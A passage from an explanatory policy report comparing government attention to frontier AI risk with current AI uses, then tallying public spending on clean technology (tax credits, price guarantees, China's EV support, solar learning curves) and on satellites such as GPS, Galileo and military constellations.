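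American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020, according to Stanford HAI. Most of the growth came after warnings about extinction had become common. Many of the prominent laws deal with current uses such as companion chatbots and deepfakes, and only a few concern frontier models. This suggests that concern about frontier risks did not simply crowd out attention to current uses, although states might have passed even more laws on current uses if nobody had raised those risks.

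The EU looks more like an example of it, because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2026 while the duties for hiring and credit software were delayed. But late standards and industry pressure explain that delay, and there is no evidence that legislators traded one set of rules for the other. The UK is a stronger example, since its October package funded the AI Security Institute but none of the short-staffed regulators that oversee current uses.

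### Too little attention, or too much?

The case for more attention to transformative AI rests partly on timing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2026. If AI companies are speeding up their own research, a government that waits for clear proof of danger may act five years too late. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which 30 countries supported, describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society exposed. Some harms, such as an epidemic, would also be impossible to reverse, whereas a court can compensate a rejected job applicant.

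Those who want less attention paid to transformative AI give several reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect economic change to take decades because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They prefer measures that help society withstand many kinds of failure, such as better cyber security, and warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power. Other critics suspect that large developers promote fears about distant risks because complicated rules would burden smaller competitors, or because the fears make their products seem more impressive.

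The argument about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and factories but less so for cyber attacks, since a criminal group does not need to retrain thousands of employees before it uses a new model. Burnham said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The suspicion about motives also deserves attention, but several large companies have lobbied against frontier rules, and a warning can still be correct if the people giving it are self-interested.

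The disagreement matters more for legislation than for funding. Raising the American testing centre's budget to the $100 million that Obernolte proposed would cost about 2 percent of the sum pledged for AI in science, so it need not reduce funding for current uses. Legislative time and people who can test frontier models are scarcer than money. Obernolte's bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. He also proposed removing this limit, but withdrew both amendments.

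## What have governments spent on clean technology, and what did it buy?

Governments worldwide spent about $405 billion on energy in 2025, or 1.4 percent of all their spending, according to *Government energy spending* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That figure covers much more than clean technology, including railways and help with fuel bills. No published total covers clean technology in the United States, the EU, the UK and China on the same basis.

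### Support by type

The most useful sources each cover part of the field. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) tracks public research, and the European Commission's *2024 Report on Energy subsidies in the EU* (2025) lists support for renewable energy. *Global Clean Investment Monitor* (Deese, Sidner and colleagues, 2025) estimates support for electric vehicles and batteries.

| Tool | United States | EU | United Kingdom | China |
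|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No official total since 2015 | $5.3 billion from the EU budget, 2024 | $2.1 billion, 2024 | Roughly $13 billion a year, estimated |
| Tax breaks | $9.5 billion for clean vehicles, 2025 | €7 billion for renewables, 2023 | Roughly $7–8 billion for electric vehicles, 2024 | $14.6 billion for electric vehicles, 2024 |
| Price guarantees | None nationally | €36 billion for renewables, 2023 | Around £2 billion a year | Closed to new projects in 2025 |
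| Loans and equity | About $34 billion in loans and guarantees by 2014 | €3 billion in cheap loans for energy efficiency, 2023 | £8.3 billion promised to Great British Energy | About $40 billion through cheap equity in vehicle and battery firms, 2018–2024 |
| Factory subsidies | $8.6 billion for batteries, 2024 | Up to €3 billion in Germany, to 2030 | £2.5 billion for vehicle makers, to 2035 | $17.5 billion for vehicles and batteries, 2024 |

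The columns differ too much in years and scope to be added together. American factory subsidies are mostly tax credits, and China's research figure, which the IEA puts at 0.07 percent of GDP, includes a lot of spending by state-owned companies. The US government has not sent the IEA its research figures since 2016. EERA, an alliance of European energy researchers, reports that the federal energy research budget fell by 8 percent in 2025.

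Only electric vehicles and batteries allow a direct comparison. The totals for 2024 below follow from amounts and shares that Deese and colleagues report, in 2023 dollars:

| | Total, 2024 | Share of GDP | Share for factories, 2018–2024 | Purchase support per vehicle, 2018 | Purchase support per vehicle, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $35 billion | 0.19% | 46% | $9,800 | $1,500 |
| EU and UK | About $22 billion | 0.10% | 11% | $8,500 | $6,500 |
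| United States | About $19 billion | 0.07% | 30% | $6,900 | $6,400 |

China's figures include local governments, while the others leave out states and regions. About 20 American states have their own schemes, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.

Higher support did not always mean more sales. Britain gave up over $14,000 in tax for each electric vehicle sold, more than three times what France paid, yet the two countries sold similar numbers. Some of that money probably went to people who would have bought an electric car anyway. The British figure is also inflated, because it is the total tax breaks for all electric cars on the road divided by the number sold that year.

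### America's tax credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean power, electric cars, home insulation and factories. Congress's estimators expected the energy credits to cost about $270 billion over ten years. In 2023 analysts at Goldman Sachs put the cost at $1.2 trillion by 2032. The estimates could differ so much because most of the credits, like the one for chip factories, had no overall limit. A battery maker, for example, could claim $35 for each kilowatt-hour of cells it made:

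10 million kilowatt-hours a year × $35 = $350 million a year

In July 2025 Congress ended or began to phase out most of the credits. This should raise about $543 billion between 2025 and 2034, or $499 billion after counting the law's other energy changes, according to *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. Congress thus expected to save about twice what it first expected the credits to cost, although the two estimates cover different years and some of the credits are older than the 2022 law.

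According to the Tax Foundation, the tax credits for buying electric cars ended on September 30, 2025, and those for home solar panels and insulation expired at the end of that year. Solar and wind farms that began construction after July 4, 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for tax credits. Congress kept the credit for battery factories but tightened its conditions.

Households may pay for some of the savings through their energy bills. Rhodium Group's *What Passage of the “One Big Beautiful Bill” Means for US Energy* (2025) estimates that the average household will pay $78 to $192 more for energy in 2035. This forecast comes from a model and depends on gas prices and electricity demand.

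The credits coincided with a boom in American battery factories. Investment more than tripled in 2023, and over 2023 and 2024 it was nearly six times the subsidies. That ratio doesn't show how much investment the credits caused, since carmakers needed batteries and had already planned some of the plants. It also overstates the investment per dollar of subsidy, because a company pays for its factory before it opens but claims the credit for years afterwards.

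### Price guarantees, grants and recovery money in the EU

European support for renewables comes mainly through guaranteed prices. Under a feed-in tariff, the owner of a solar panel receives a fixed price for each unit of electricity, while a premium tops up the market price. Electricity customers often pay for this support through their bills, so much of it does not appear in a government budget.

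Subsidies for renewables fell from €89 billion in 2020 to €61 billion in 2023, largely because higher electricity prices reduced the top-ups. Governments also spent €111 billion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2023, partly to protect consumers from high prices. The European Commission's *Energy subsidies report highlights further reduction in 2024* (2026) gives a newer total of €340 billion, but this covers all energy, including fossil fuels.

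State aid figures cover some of the same spending as the renewables total, so adding them together would count many wind and solar payments twice. Lexxion's *The 2025 Edition of the State Aid Scoreboard* (2026) reports that EU member states gave €168.2 billion in state aid in 2024, about €67 billion of it for environmental protection and energy. The Brussels Times' *EU countries cut state aid by €35b as crisis schemes phase out* gives €68.8 billion for the same category, with €30.5 billion for decarbonisation.

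The European Commission's *Scoreboard* counts the benefit to a company rather than the full sum it receives. If a government lends a wind-turbine maker €100 million at 2 percent interest when a bank would charge 5 percent, the aid is roughly €3 million a year. This is a better measure of a subsidy than the size of the loan, but it doesn't show how much the government could lose if the company fails.

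The EU also paid for clean technology from its pandemic recovery fund, which was due to end by August 2026, according to the Jacques Delors Institute's *A European State Aid Framework for the Clean Industrial Deal*. Member states had assigned about €275 billion of the fund to climate measures by early 2024. The European Court of Auditors found that this figure was at least €34.5 billion too high because countries had labelled some projects as greener than they were. The fund helps explain why grants for energy efficiency reached €32 billion in 2023.

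The Innovation Fund uses money from the sale of emission permits to help build the first large plants of their kind, such as a cement works that captures its carbon dioxide. The IEA attributes about $9 billion of the fund's awards to 2023 and puts total energy research funding from the EU budget that year at $9.2 billion. That would leave only $0.2 billion for everything else, including the EU's large contribution to nuclear fusion, so the two figures probably differ in scope or timing.

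Support for factories is smaller. Germany can spend up to €3 billion on them by the end of 2030, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU greenlights €3 bln state-aid scheme for net-zero technology production in Germany*. The Commission has also proposed an Industrial Decarbonisation Bank to "mobilise" €100 billion. Like InvestAI's total, this figure should not be counted as public spending.

The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026) estimates that wind and solar power added since 2021 saved the EU more than €5 billion on gas in 2025. This figure covers only one year of savings from equipment that should last for decades, but it doesn't subtract the cost of the equipment.

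### Contracts, carbon capture and a public company in Britain

Britain's main tool is the contract for difference, which guarantees a generator a "strike price". Suppose a wind farm has a strike price of £80 per megawatt-hour and sells a million megawatt-hours a year:

Market price £60: the scheme pays the wind farm £20 × 1 million = £20 million

Market price £100: the wind farm pays back £20 × 1 million = £20 million

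The guarantee makes it cheaper to borrow for a new wind farm, and developers compete for contracts by offering low strike prices. In 2012 prices, winning bids for offshore wind fell from about £115–120 in 2015 to £37 in 2022. No offshore developer bid in 2023, because construction and borrowing costs had risen and the government had set its maximum price too low. The winning price in the next auction was £59.

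The IEA reports that Britain allocated $56 billion in 2025 to the company that manages these contracts. Payments have been around £2 billion a year, so the $56 billion probably includes obligations due over many years.

In 2024 the UK government promised up to £21.7 billion over 25 years for carbon capture, or less than £0.9 billion a year. Two earlier attempts cost about £168 million and produced no plant. Construction has now started on two storage sites off the coast, and the first large capture project linked to them is due to open in 2028, so there are no results to judge yet.

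Great British Energy is a state-owned company that invests in clean power. The government promised £8.3 billion for it in 2024, then in 2025 assigned £2.5 billion of that to small nuclear reactors. Most of its projects are still at an early stage.

### Three ways to count China's support for electric cars

*The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimates Chinese support for electric vehicles at $230.9 billion between 2009 and 2023. The total includes rebates for buyers, an exemption from the 10 percent sales tax, funding for charging points and research, and government purchases of vehicles. The rebates and tax exemption make up most of it.

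Several parts of the estimate rest on assumptions. For example, CSIS assumed that half of the vehicles the government bought were electric, and that 90 percent of public research on cars concerned electric ones. To calculate the tax exemption, it assumed an average price of 250,000 yuan for a passenger car:

250,000 yuan × 10% = 25,000 yuan per car, or about $3,500

That is probably too much, since many Chinese electric cars cost far less. China's tax authority reported exemptions of $17.2 billion for 2023, while CSIS had estimated $39.6 billion. Using the official figure would cut total support that year from $45.3 billion to $22.9 billion, and support per vehicle from almost $4,800 to about $2,400. CSIS kept its own figure because the tax authority had not published figures for earlier years or explained its method.

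CSIS still considers its total conservative, because it leaves out cheap land, cheap credit, local governments' investments and subsidies to battery makers. Deese and colleagues include some of these and estimate about $158 billion in support for vehicles and batteries between 2018 and 2024, a quarter of it from state-backed shareholders who accepted low returns. To measure the shareholders' part, they compared each firm's return on capital with the normal return for its industry worldwide and counted the shortfall as a subsidy. This method captures real support, but it can also count low returns caused by bad management as subsidies.

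China's support for solar power is harder to total. It relied on guaranteed prices for generators, and by 2021 the national fund that paid for them owed roughly 400 billion yuan in overdue payments. A 2022 IEA report found that China had invested over $50 billion in new solar factories since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, but that figure includes private money.

### How buying solar panels makes them cheaper

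When a government guarantees a good price for solar power, more people buy panels. Manufacturers then build bigger factories, order specialised machines and learn to waste less silicon. This makes panels cheaper, so the government can guarantee later buyers a lower price for their power.

Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost of each unit falls by a fixed share whenever total output to date doubles:

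C = C₀ × (1 − L)ⁿ, where n = log₂(Q ÷ Q₀)

C₀ is the starting cost, L is the learning rate, Q₀ is total output at the start and Q is total output now. The exponent n is the number of doublings. Solar panels have had a learning rate of about 20 percent. Suppose they cost $4 per watt when the world has made 10 gigawatts of them:

| Doublings | Total output | Cost per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 GW | $4.00 |
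| 1 | 20 GW | $3.20 |
| 2 | 40 GW | $2.56 |
| 3 | 80 GW | $2.05 |
| 4 | 160 GW | $1.64 |
| 5 | 320 GW | $1.31 |

After five doublings, output is 32 times as large and the cost has fallen by 67 percent, because 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The first doubling takes 10 gigawatts of new panels and the fifth takes 160, so costs fall more slowly unless the market keeps growing quickly.

The curve also shows how much extra early buyers pay. In this example, the 310 gigawatts of new panels cost about $560 billion, which is $153 billion more than they would have cost at the final price. If panels can't compete until they cost $1.31 a watt, subsidies have to cover that $153 billion. A country that waits can buy panels at the lower price without having paid any of the extra cost.

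### How much of the fall did policy cause?

The price of solar panels fell by more than 99 percent between the mid-1970s and 2019. A learning curve relates that fall to growing sales, but it doesn't prove that sales caused it, since cheaper panels also attract more buyers. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) found that, across 62 technologies, a formula based on time alone predicted costs almost as well as one based on output. The effects of time and output are hard to separate because output usually grew at a steady rate.

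In *Beyond the Learning Curve* (2006), Gregory Nemet found that bigger factories, more efficient panels and cheaper silicon explained most of the fall in solar costs, and that production experience explained little. Policy could still have mattered, since companies will not build big factories without customers. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed about 60 percent of the fall between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market. That estimate rests on an assumption about how many panels people would have bought without subsidies. The case that policy lowered costs is strongest for 2000 to 2012, when ordinary solar power was too expensive to sell widely without government support.

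The IEA reports that evaluations of several long-running public energy research programmes in the US found economic benefits at least three times their cost. A country that pays for research does not always develop the industry that uses it. The British government funded the first lithium-ion battery patent in 1981, but China now makes most of the world's batteries.

### German rooftops and an American bankruptcy

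In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50.6 cents for each kilowatt-hour for 20 years. A family whose roof produced 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year could earn:

4,500 × €0.506 = €2,277 a year

By 2025 the owner of a new small solar system received about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for surplus power. No country did more than Germany to create the early solar market. Its capacity grew from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to more than 30 gigawatts in 2012, roughly a third of the world's total at the time.

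Germans paid for this through a surcharge for all renewables, which peaked at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017, or about €240 a year for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Across the EU, the Commission's figures for solar subsidies add up to €276 billion between 2015 and 2023, much of it for old panels with generous 20-year contracts. Early German solar was also an expensive way to cut emissions, at several hundred euros per tonne of carbon dioxide. The policy did not secure a German solar industry either. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012 as Chinese competitors cut their prices. The policy succeeded mainly because it helped make solar power cheap for the rest of the world.

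In 2009 the US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a Californian company that made tube-shaped solar panels without silicon. Silicon had recently cost over $400 a kilogram, but by the time Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011 it cost around $50, and ordinary panels were much cheaper than Solyndra's. The government had backed one design just as the cost of rival panels was falling fastest, and taxpayers lost nearly all of the roughly $528 million the company had drawn.

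Most of the loans did well, even though Solyndra made the loan programme notorious. By late 2014 the programme had lost about $780 million, or 2.3 percent of the $34 billion it had committed, and had collected $810 million in interest. It still did not quite make a profit, because the government had to pay interest on the money it lent. Tesla repaid a $465 million loan nine years early, which cancelled the government's option to buy shares in the company. As a result, taxpayers did not share in one of the programme's biggest successes, although they had carried the risk of failure.

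### Too many factories in China

China's support created more factories than customers needed. In 2023 its battery makers used less than 40 percent of their capacity, according to IEA figures cited by CSIS, and the country could make almost nine times as much anode material as the world's electric cars required. By 2024 the world's solar factories, most of them Chinese, could make about twice as many panels as people installed, and many manufacturers were selling at a loss.

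China had about 200 makers of electric vehicles in 2024, few of them profitable. CSIS doubts that this resulted from a plan to dominate the industry, and blames a system in which support lasts too long and reaches too many firms. Deese and colleagues found signs of the same problem. Investment in Chinese vehicle and battery factories averaged about five times the subsidies between 2018 and 2022, but only three times in 2024. Some of the later support came from state shareholders that kept their stakes in older carmakers that were losing money as drivers switched away from petrol cars.

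Subsidies explain only part of the low prices of Chinese electric cars. Rhodium Group's *Why Are Chinese EVs So Cheap* estimates that direct grants gave BYD, China's largest electric carmaker, an advantage of $292 per vehicle over Tesla. Most of BYD's advantage came from how it is organised and its lower costs. But the $292 excludes the years of rebates that helped BYD become so large. Tesla also receives cheap credit in China, so comparing the two companies understates how much the state has helped both.

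The surplus has benefited foreign buyers but taken sales from foreign carmakers. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 102.5 percent in 2024, which kept almost all of them out. The EU added duties of 7.8 to 35.5 percent to its usual 10 percent tariff, but 55 percent of the battery-electric cars it imported that year came from China. European purchase subsidies rarely require a car to be made in Europe, so some of that money supported production in Chinese factories.

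## What have governments spent on satellites, and what did it buy?

Governments have usually bought satellites themselves, whereas they subsidise other buyers of clean technology. Worldwide, they budgeted €119 billion for space in 2025, 3 percent less than in 2024, according to the European Space Agency's annual survey (ESA, 2026). Much of that money went to astronauts, science and rockets rather than to satellites that people on the ground use.

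### Space budgets, and the satellites inside them

Novaspace's *Global Space Spending Reaches $137B, Marking a Defense‑Led Era* (2026) puts global space spending at $137.4 billion. Novaspace, a consultancy, supplies ESA's figures for countries outside Europe. New Space Economy's *137 Billion Reasons Why the Space Economy Is Just Getting Started* reproduces Novaspace's country table.

| Budget | 2025 | Scope |
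|---|---|---|
| United States | $77.1 billion | Civil and military |
| China | $20.4 billion | Civil and military, probably too low |
| EU | $3.3 billion | The EU's own budget, without its members' |
| ESA and two smaller European bodies | $6.8 billion | Overlaps with national budgets |
| United Kingdom | $1.2 billion | Includes payments to ESA |

Adding the European rows together would count some money twice, because the national budgets include payments to ESA. ESA's own total for the EU countries, Britain, Norway and Switzerland is €13.5 billion.

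ESA thinks the Chinese figure is too low, since China publishes little and its prices differ from Western ones. China accounted for 46 percent of the weight governments launched in 2025, and the United States for 27 percent. Weight is also a poor measure, because a supply ship for a space station weighs far more than a navigation satellite, and the count leaves out the private satellites whose services the US government buys.

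Even the US figures depend on definitions. ESA puts the military share of US space spending at 67 percent, while the OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026) puts it at 46.3 percent. On a budget of $77.1 billion, the difference is about $16 billion a year. The OECD warns that many programmes are secret or have both military and civilian uses. For civil spending, *Government Spending on Civil Space Topped $42 Billion in FY2026* (Marcia Smith, 2026) reports a count of $42.6 billion across 19 agencies, but ESA's percentages imply only about $25 billion, little more than NASA's budget.

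No public survey separates satellite spending from other spending for all four governments. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 allows a partial breakdown for the US. *Pentagon budget 2027* (Munoz) lists $8.6 billion for satellite communications, $6.9 billion for missile warning and tracking, and $1.3 billion for navigation and timing.

2027 request: $8.6 billion + $6.9 billion + $1.3 billion = $16.8 billion

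2026 funding: $4.1 billion + $4.1 billion + $1.3 billion = $9.5 billion

Neither sum includes secret satellites. The EU is simpler, because it flies no astronauts and spends most of its space budget on satellites. It set aside €14.9 billion for 2021–2027, or about €2.1 billion a year. The main programmes compare as follows:

| Programme | Purpose | Public money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS (US) | Navigation | Over $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 | Appropriated |
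| Galileo and a smaller companion system (EU) | Navigation | €19.5 billion, 2007–2027 | Budgeted |
| BeiDou (China) | Navigation | About $10 billion by 2020 | Press estimate |
| Copernicus (EU) | Earth observation | €9.7 billion, 2014–2027 | Budgeted |
| Space Development Agency satellites (US) | Military communications and missile tracking | Nearly $35 billion to 2029 | Planned |
| IRIS² (EU) | Secure communications | €6.5 billion of a €10.6 billion total | Contracted in 2024 |
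| OneWeb stake (UK) | Broadband | $500 million in 2020, €163 million in 2025 | Paid |

### Why nobody sells a navigation signal

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to work out how far away the satellite is:

distance = speed of light × travel time

Light covers 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock error that small would put a ship's calculated position off by 300 metres. Phones lack the atomic clocks that navigation satellites carry, so a phone needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position in three dimensions and correct its own clock. Keeping four in view everywhere on Earth takes about 24 satellites. A company that had spent heavily to launch ten would still have almost nothing to sell.

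A complete navigation system is also hard to sell. The signal travels one way, so the operator cannot tell who is using it, and serving a million more users costs nothing extra. Economists call such a service a public good. An operator could encrypt the signal and charge for the key, but few customers would pay while another system is free. According to the US government's web page *Who Pays for GPS?*, US law bars direct user fees for the civilian GPS signal, and the government has no plans to privatise the system.

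Governments also pay for satellites because they do not want to depend on another country's armed forces. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, with errors of up to 100 metres, and other governments could not be sure it would never do so again. This is why the EU and China each built a system that largely duplicates GPS. The duplication also helps users, because a phone that receives several systems gets a better fix between tall buildings.

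### What GPS costs

The Pentagon had spent more than $10 billion on GPS by the time the full constellation was working in 1995. Annual funding has since varied with the number of satellites on order. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $731 million. Congressional negotiators then put $528 million into their defence bill for two new satellites, according to Defense Daily's *$528 Million For Two More GPS IIIFs*. If that came on top of the request, the total was about $1.26 billion, close to the $1.3 billion that Munoz gives for navigation and timing. These sums cover development and purchases but not the cost of running the system.

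Some of the money bought nothing usable. In April 2026 the Pentagon cancelled a new ground control system for GPS after spending about $6.27 billion on it, more than eight times the entire GPS budget request for that year. According to U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026), the Space Force accepted the software from Raytheon in July 2025, but when it tested the software with the rest of GPS, it found faults that could have put existing military and civilian services at risk. It will keep upgrading the old control system, which it had improved in small steps for ten years while waiting for the new one.

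### How much is GPS worth?

The best-known estimate of the economic benefits of GPS comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI for the US standards agency NIST. It puts the benefits to ten American industries at $1.4 trillion since 1983, about 90 percent of it after 2010 (RTI International, *New Report Reveals Economic Benefits from Private Sector Use of GPS*). About half came from telecommunications, because mobile networks use the satellites' clocks to coordinate their signals. The estimate is based on consultations with nearly 200 experts, surveys of smartphone users and professional surveyors, economic models and national statistics.

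The main weakness is that nobody can observe a world without GPS. O'Connor and colleagues assumed that older technologies would have kept improving, especially Loran, a network of ground-based radio transmitters, and counted only the benefits GPS added beyond them. RNTF, which campaigns for a backup to GPS, considers this approach hard to reconcile with the study's description of GPS as transformative. The true benefit is larger than estimated if Loran would have stagnated, and smaller if Europe or Japan would have built a satellite system sooner. Leveson (2019), in a review for the government's GPS advisory board, added that the study implicitly includes the benefits of all navigation satellites, so some of the benefit attributed to GPS comes from foreign systems.

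The basic finding survives a large error, though. Suppose the true benefit was only a tenth of the estimate, and that GPS cost $2 billion in every year from 1973 to 2017:

Benefit: $1.4 trillion × 0.1 = $140 billion

Cost: 45 years × $2 billion = $90 billion

The study's ratio of benefits to costs deserves much less trust than its conclusion that GPS has been worth having.

Wide use of GPS also makes a failure expensive. *US Would See $1B in Economic Losses During GPS Outage* (Rivers, 2019) reports an estimate by O'Connor and colleagues that an outage would cost the United States $1 billion a day, and 50 percent more in the planting season. The OECD reports that interference incidents affecting European air transport rose more than 22-fold between 2021 and 2025. The newest GPS satellites resist jamming better, but only on their military signals. The US Transportation Department has nevertheless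 asked Congress to repeal a law requiring it to provide a backup for GPS timing, arguing that one federal system could not suit every user and would harm private suppliers.

### Galileo, from partnership to public programme

In 2000 the European Commission expected Galileo to cost about €3.2 billion to build. The public would pay the €1.1 billion for development, and private investors would pay about two thirds of the €2.1 billion for building and launching the rest of the satellites.

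Public share: €1.1 billion + (€2.1 billion ÷ 3) = €1.8 billion

Running the system was supposed to cost another €220 million a year from 2008. Companies would compete for a long contract to build and operate it, then earn their money back from encrypted services and fees on receivers.

Two groups of companies bid, but they merged in 2005, which left the EU with no other bidder to negotiate with. The eight companies in the merged group then argued over who would do which work and where to put the control centres. They would also have to sell a signal in competition with free GPS. They wanted governments to guarantee part of their income and to carry the risk that the design failed or that a faulty signal caused an accident. In early 2007 they still had not set up the joint company that was to sign the contract. Transport ministers gave them until May 10, the companies missed the deadline,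 and the ministers ended the talks in June.

The European Court of Auditors later concluded that the Commission had prepared the partnership poorly and that the body in charge of the talks had an unrealistic task. That seems fair, because private investors can take on the risk of high construction costs, but the largest risk here was that there would be no paying customers, which the companies could do little about.

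The EU then decided to pay for all of Galileo itself. It found €3.4 billion for 2007–2013, much of it from unspent farm subsidies. It allocated another €7.1 billion in its next seven-year budget and €9 billion in the one after, with both sums covering Galileo and EGNOS, a smaller system that corrects GPS signals for aircraft.

Budgets, 2007–2027: €3.4 billion + €7.1 billion + €9 billion = €19.5 billion

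Original plan, with 20 years of running costs: €3.2 billion + (20 × €0.22 billion) = €7.6 billion

The budgets come to about two and a half times the plan, even without the money spent before 2007. Some of the difference is inflation, and some pays for EGNOS and for a second generation of satellites, so the true overrun is smaller.

Galileo was also late. The Commission had planned full service by 2008, but the first services began in December 2016. In 2014 a Russian rocket left two satellites in the wrong orbit, and in July 2019 a fault in the ground equipment took the system down for almost a week. It now works well, and ordinary phones use it alongside GPS.

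Yet Galileo has not made Europe fully independent. Europe stopped using Russian rockets after the invasion of Ukraine, and its new rocket, Ariane 6, was late, so in 2024 the EU paid the American company SpaceX to launch four Galileo satellites. Ariane 6 first launched Galileo satellites in 2025.

Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo through the EU budget. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the bloc excluded British firms from work on the encrypted service for governments, which only members could help to build. In 2018 Theresa May's government gave up using Galileo for defence and set aside £92 million to design a British system, which it expected to cost £3–5 billion. Ministers abandoned the plan in September 2020. British phones still receive Galileo's open signal, and the armed forces use GPS. In 2025 the government announced £155 million for more resilient timing and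 navigation, including ground transmitters similar to Loran.

### BeiDou and Copernicus

China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003 and promised €200 million, but European governments kept it away from the sensitive parts, and it turned to its own system, BeiDou. BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and the whole world from 2020. China has published no full account of the cost. The usual figure of $10 billion comes from press reports, and it is unclear whether it includes launches, ground stations or subsidies for receivers, so the figure is weak evidence that China built its system more cheaply than Europe did.

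A Chinese industry association valued satellite navigation and related services at 576 billion yuan in 2024, or about $80 billion. That figure measures sales, including sales of devices that would exist without BeiDou, so it is not comparable to RTI's estimate of benefits.

Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, photographs land, sea and air and gives the data away. Farmers can use it to see which fields are dry, and rescue teams can use it to map floods. The case for free data rests partly on American experience. The United States used to sell images from its Landsat satellites, and sold about 25,000 in its best year. After it made them free in 2008, users downloaded more than a million within about a year. The satellites and their running costs had hardly changed, so the price had been keeping out users who would have cost almost nothing to serve.

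A 2019 report by the consultancy PwC for the Commission estimated the economic benefits of Copernicus, which downloads don't measure. It expected the programme to generate €16–21 billion from an investment of €8.2 billion. Part of that was a forecast, and the Commission, which owns the programme, paid for the study. Broader claims need even more care. The OECD cites an estimate that satellites "support" around 18 percent of British GDP, which could include a supermarket whose lorries use satellite navigation, even though most of its sales would continue without it.

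### Military constellations

American military satellites are now the fastest-growing part of the field. *FY 2026 Defense Space Budget* (Wilson, 2025) explains that the Space Force expected $40.1 billion for fiscal year 2026, with $26.3 billion from its budget request and $13.8 billion from a budget reconciliation law. It seems to have received about $32 billion. *Space Force Funding Could Be Record High, If Congress Agrees* could not trace the rest, though some probably went into a separate account for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield.

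For 2027 the administration requested $71.3 billion, more than twice as much. But $12.1 billion of that depends on the same doubtful reconciliation bill as the funding for the Pentagon's drones and AI computing. The House Appropriations Committee approved 94 percent of the remaining $59.2 billion, so much of the increase could survive without that bill. Defense Daily's *Aerospace Report Examines Defense And Space Growth In FY ‘27 Budget Request* reports that classified work, missile warning, target tracking and command systems account for over 75 percent of the growth. According to the Space Force Association's *The Presidential Budget Request for FY2027 asks for nearly double the funding*, classified research alone would rise from $6.56 billion to $17.33 billion.

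Many of the new satellites would serve Golden Dome. Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026) describes a network that would pass data from sensors in space to weapons on land, at sea and in the air. ESA cites a Pentagon estimate of $185 billion over ten years for the whole shield, and a Congressional Budget Office estimate of about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The difference in periods explains only part of the gap.

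The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon office, is building a network of hundreds of small satellites in low orbits. These would be harder for an enemy to destroy than a few large ones, and the agency can replace them every few years with better models. In *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*, Novelly (2026) reports that the agency resumed launches in July 2026 after delays and criticism from auditors, while Congress was considering whether to merge it into the Space Force.

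### From builder to customer

Private operators accounted for 23 percent of the satellites launched in 2010. By 2025 their share was 88 percent, according to the OECD, and SpaceX had about 60 percent of all working satellites. SpaceX sells broadband from low orbit through its Starlink network, which made up 70 percent of the total weight launched in 2025.

Public money helped to create this industry. From 2006 NASA paid SpaceX $396 million towards a rocket and a cargo capsule, in instalments tied to milestones, then signed a $1.6 billion contract for deliveries to the space station. NASA later estimated that developing the rocket, Falcon 9, in its usual way could have cost up to $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million. The comparison relies on a cost model, but even NASA's lower estimate of $1.7 billion was more than five times what SpaceX spent. Unlike Galileo's investors,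 SpaceX had a customer that was certain to need the service, and it could also sell launches to others.

Novaspace calls the new approach "Buy Before Build", in which governments look for a commercial service before ordering their own system. They have gone furthest with this in launches and communications. In 2024 the Space Force raised the ceiling on its contracts for low-orbit communications from $900 million to $13 billion, although it may spend less than that. Its purchases of data have been much smaller. *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* (Albon, 2026) cites a GAO finding that the service spent nearly $124 million on commercial space data and services between 2023 and 2025, or about $41 million a year, which is a tiny fraction of its budget.

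Although many satellites are privately owned, ESA estimates that governments and other public bodies account for 80 percent of demand in the €75 billion market for building and launching spacecraft. Private investment in space companies reached a record €11.7 billion in 2025, about a tenth of what governments budgeted for space. Novaspace's *National Space Programs 2025* (2026) forecasts that government spending on space will grow by more than 20 percent in 2026, mainly because of defence.

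A government that buys a service saves the cost of building a system but gives up some control. Starlink kept Ukraine's army connected after the Russian invasion in 2022. That September, the company's owner, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to switch the service on near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. No government had a contract that allowed it to overrule him.

### Paying for an alternative to Starlink

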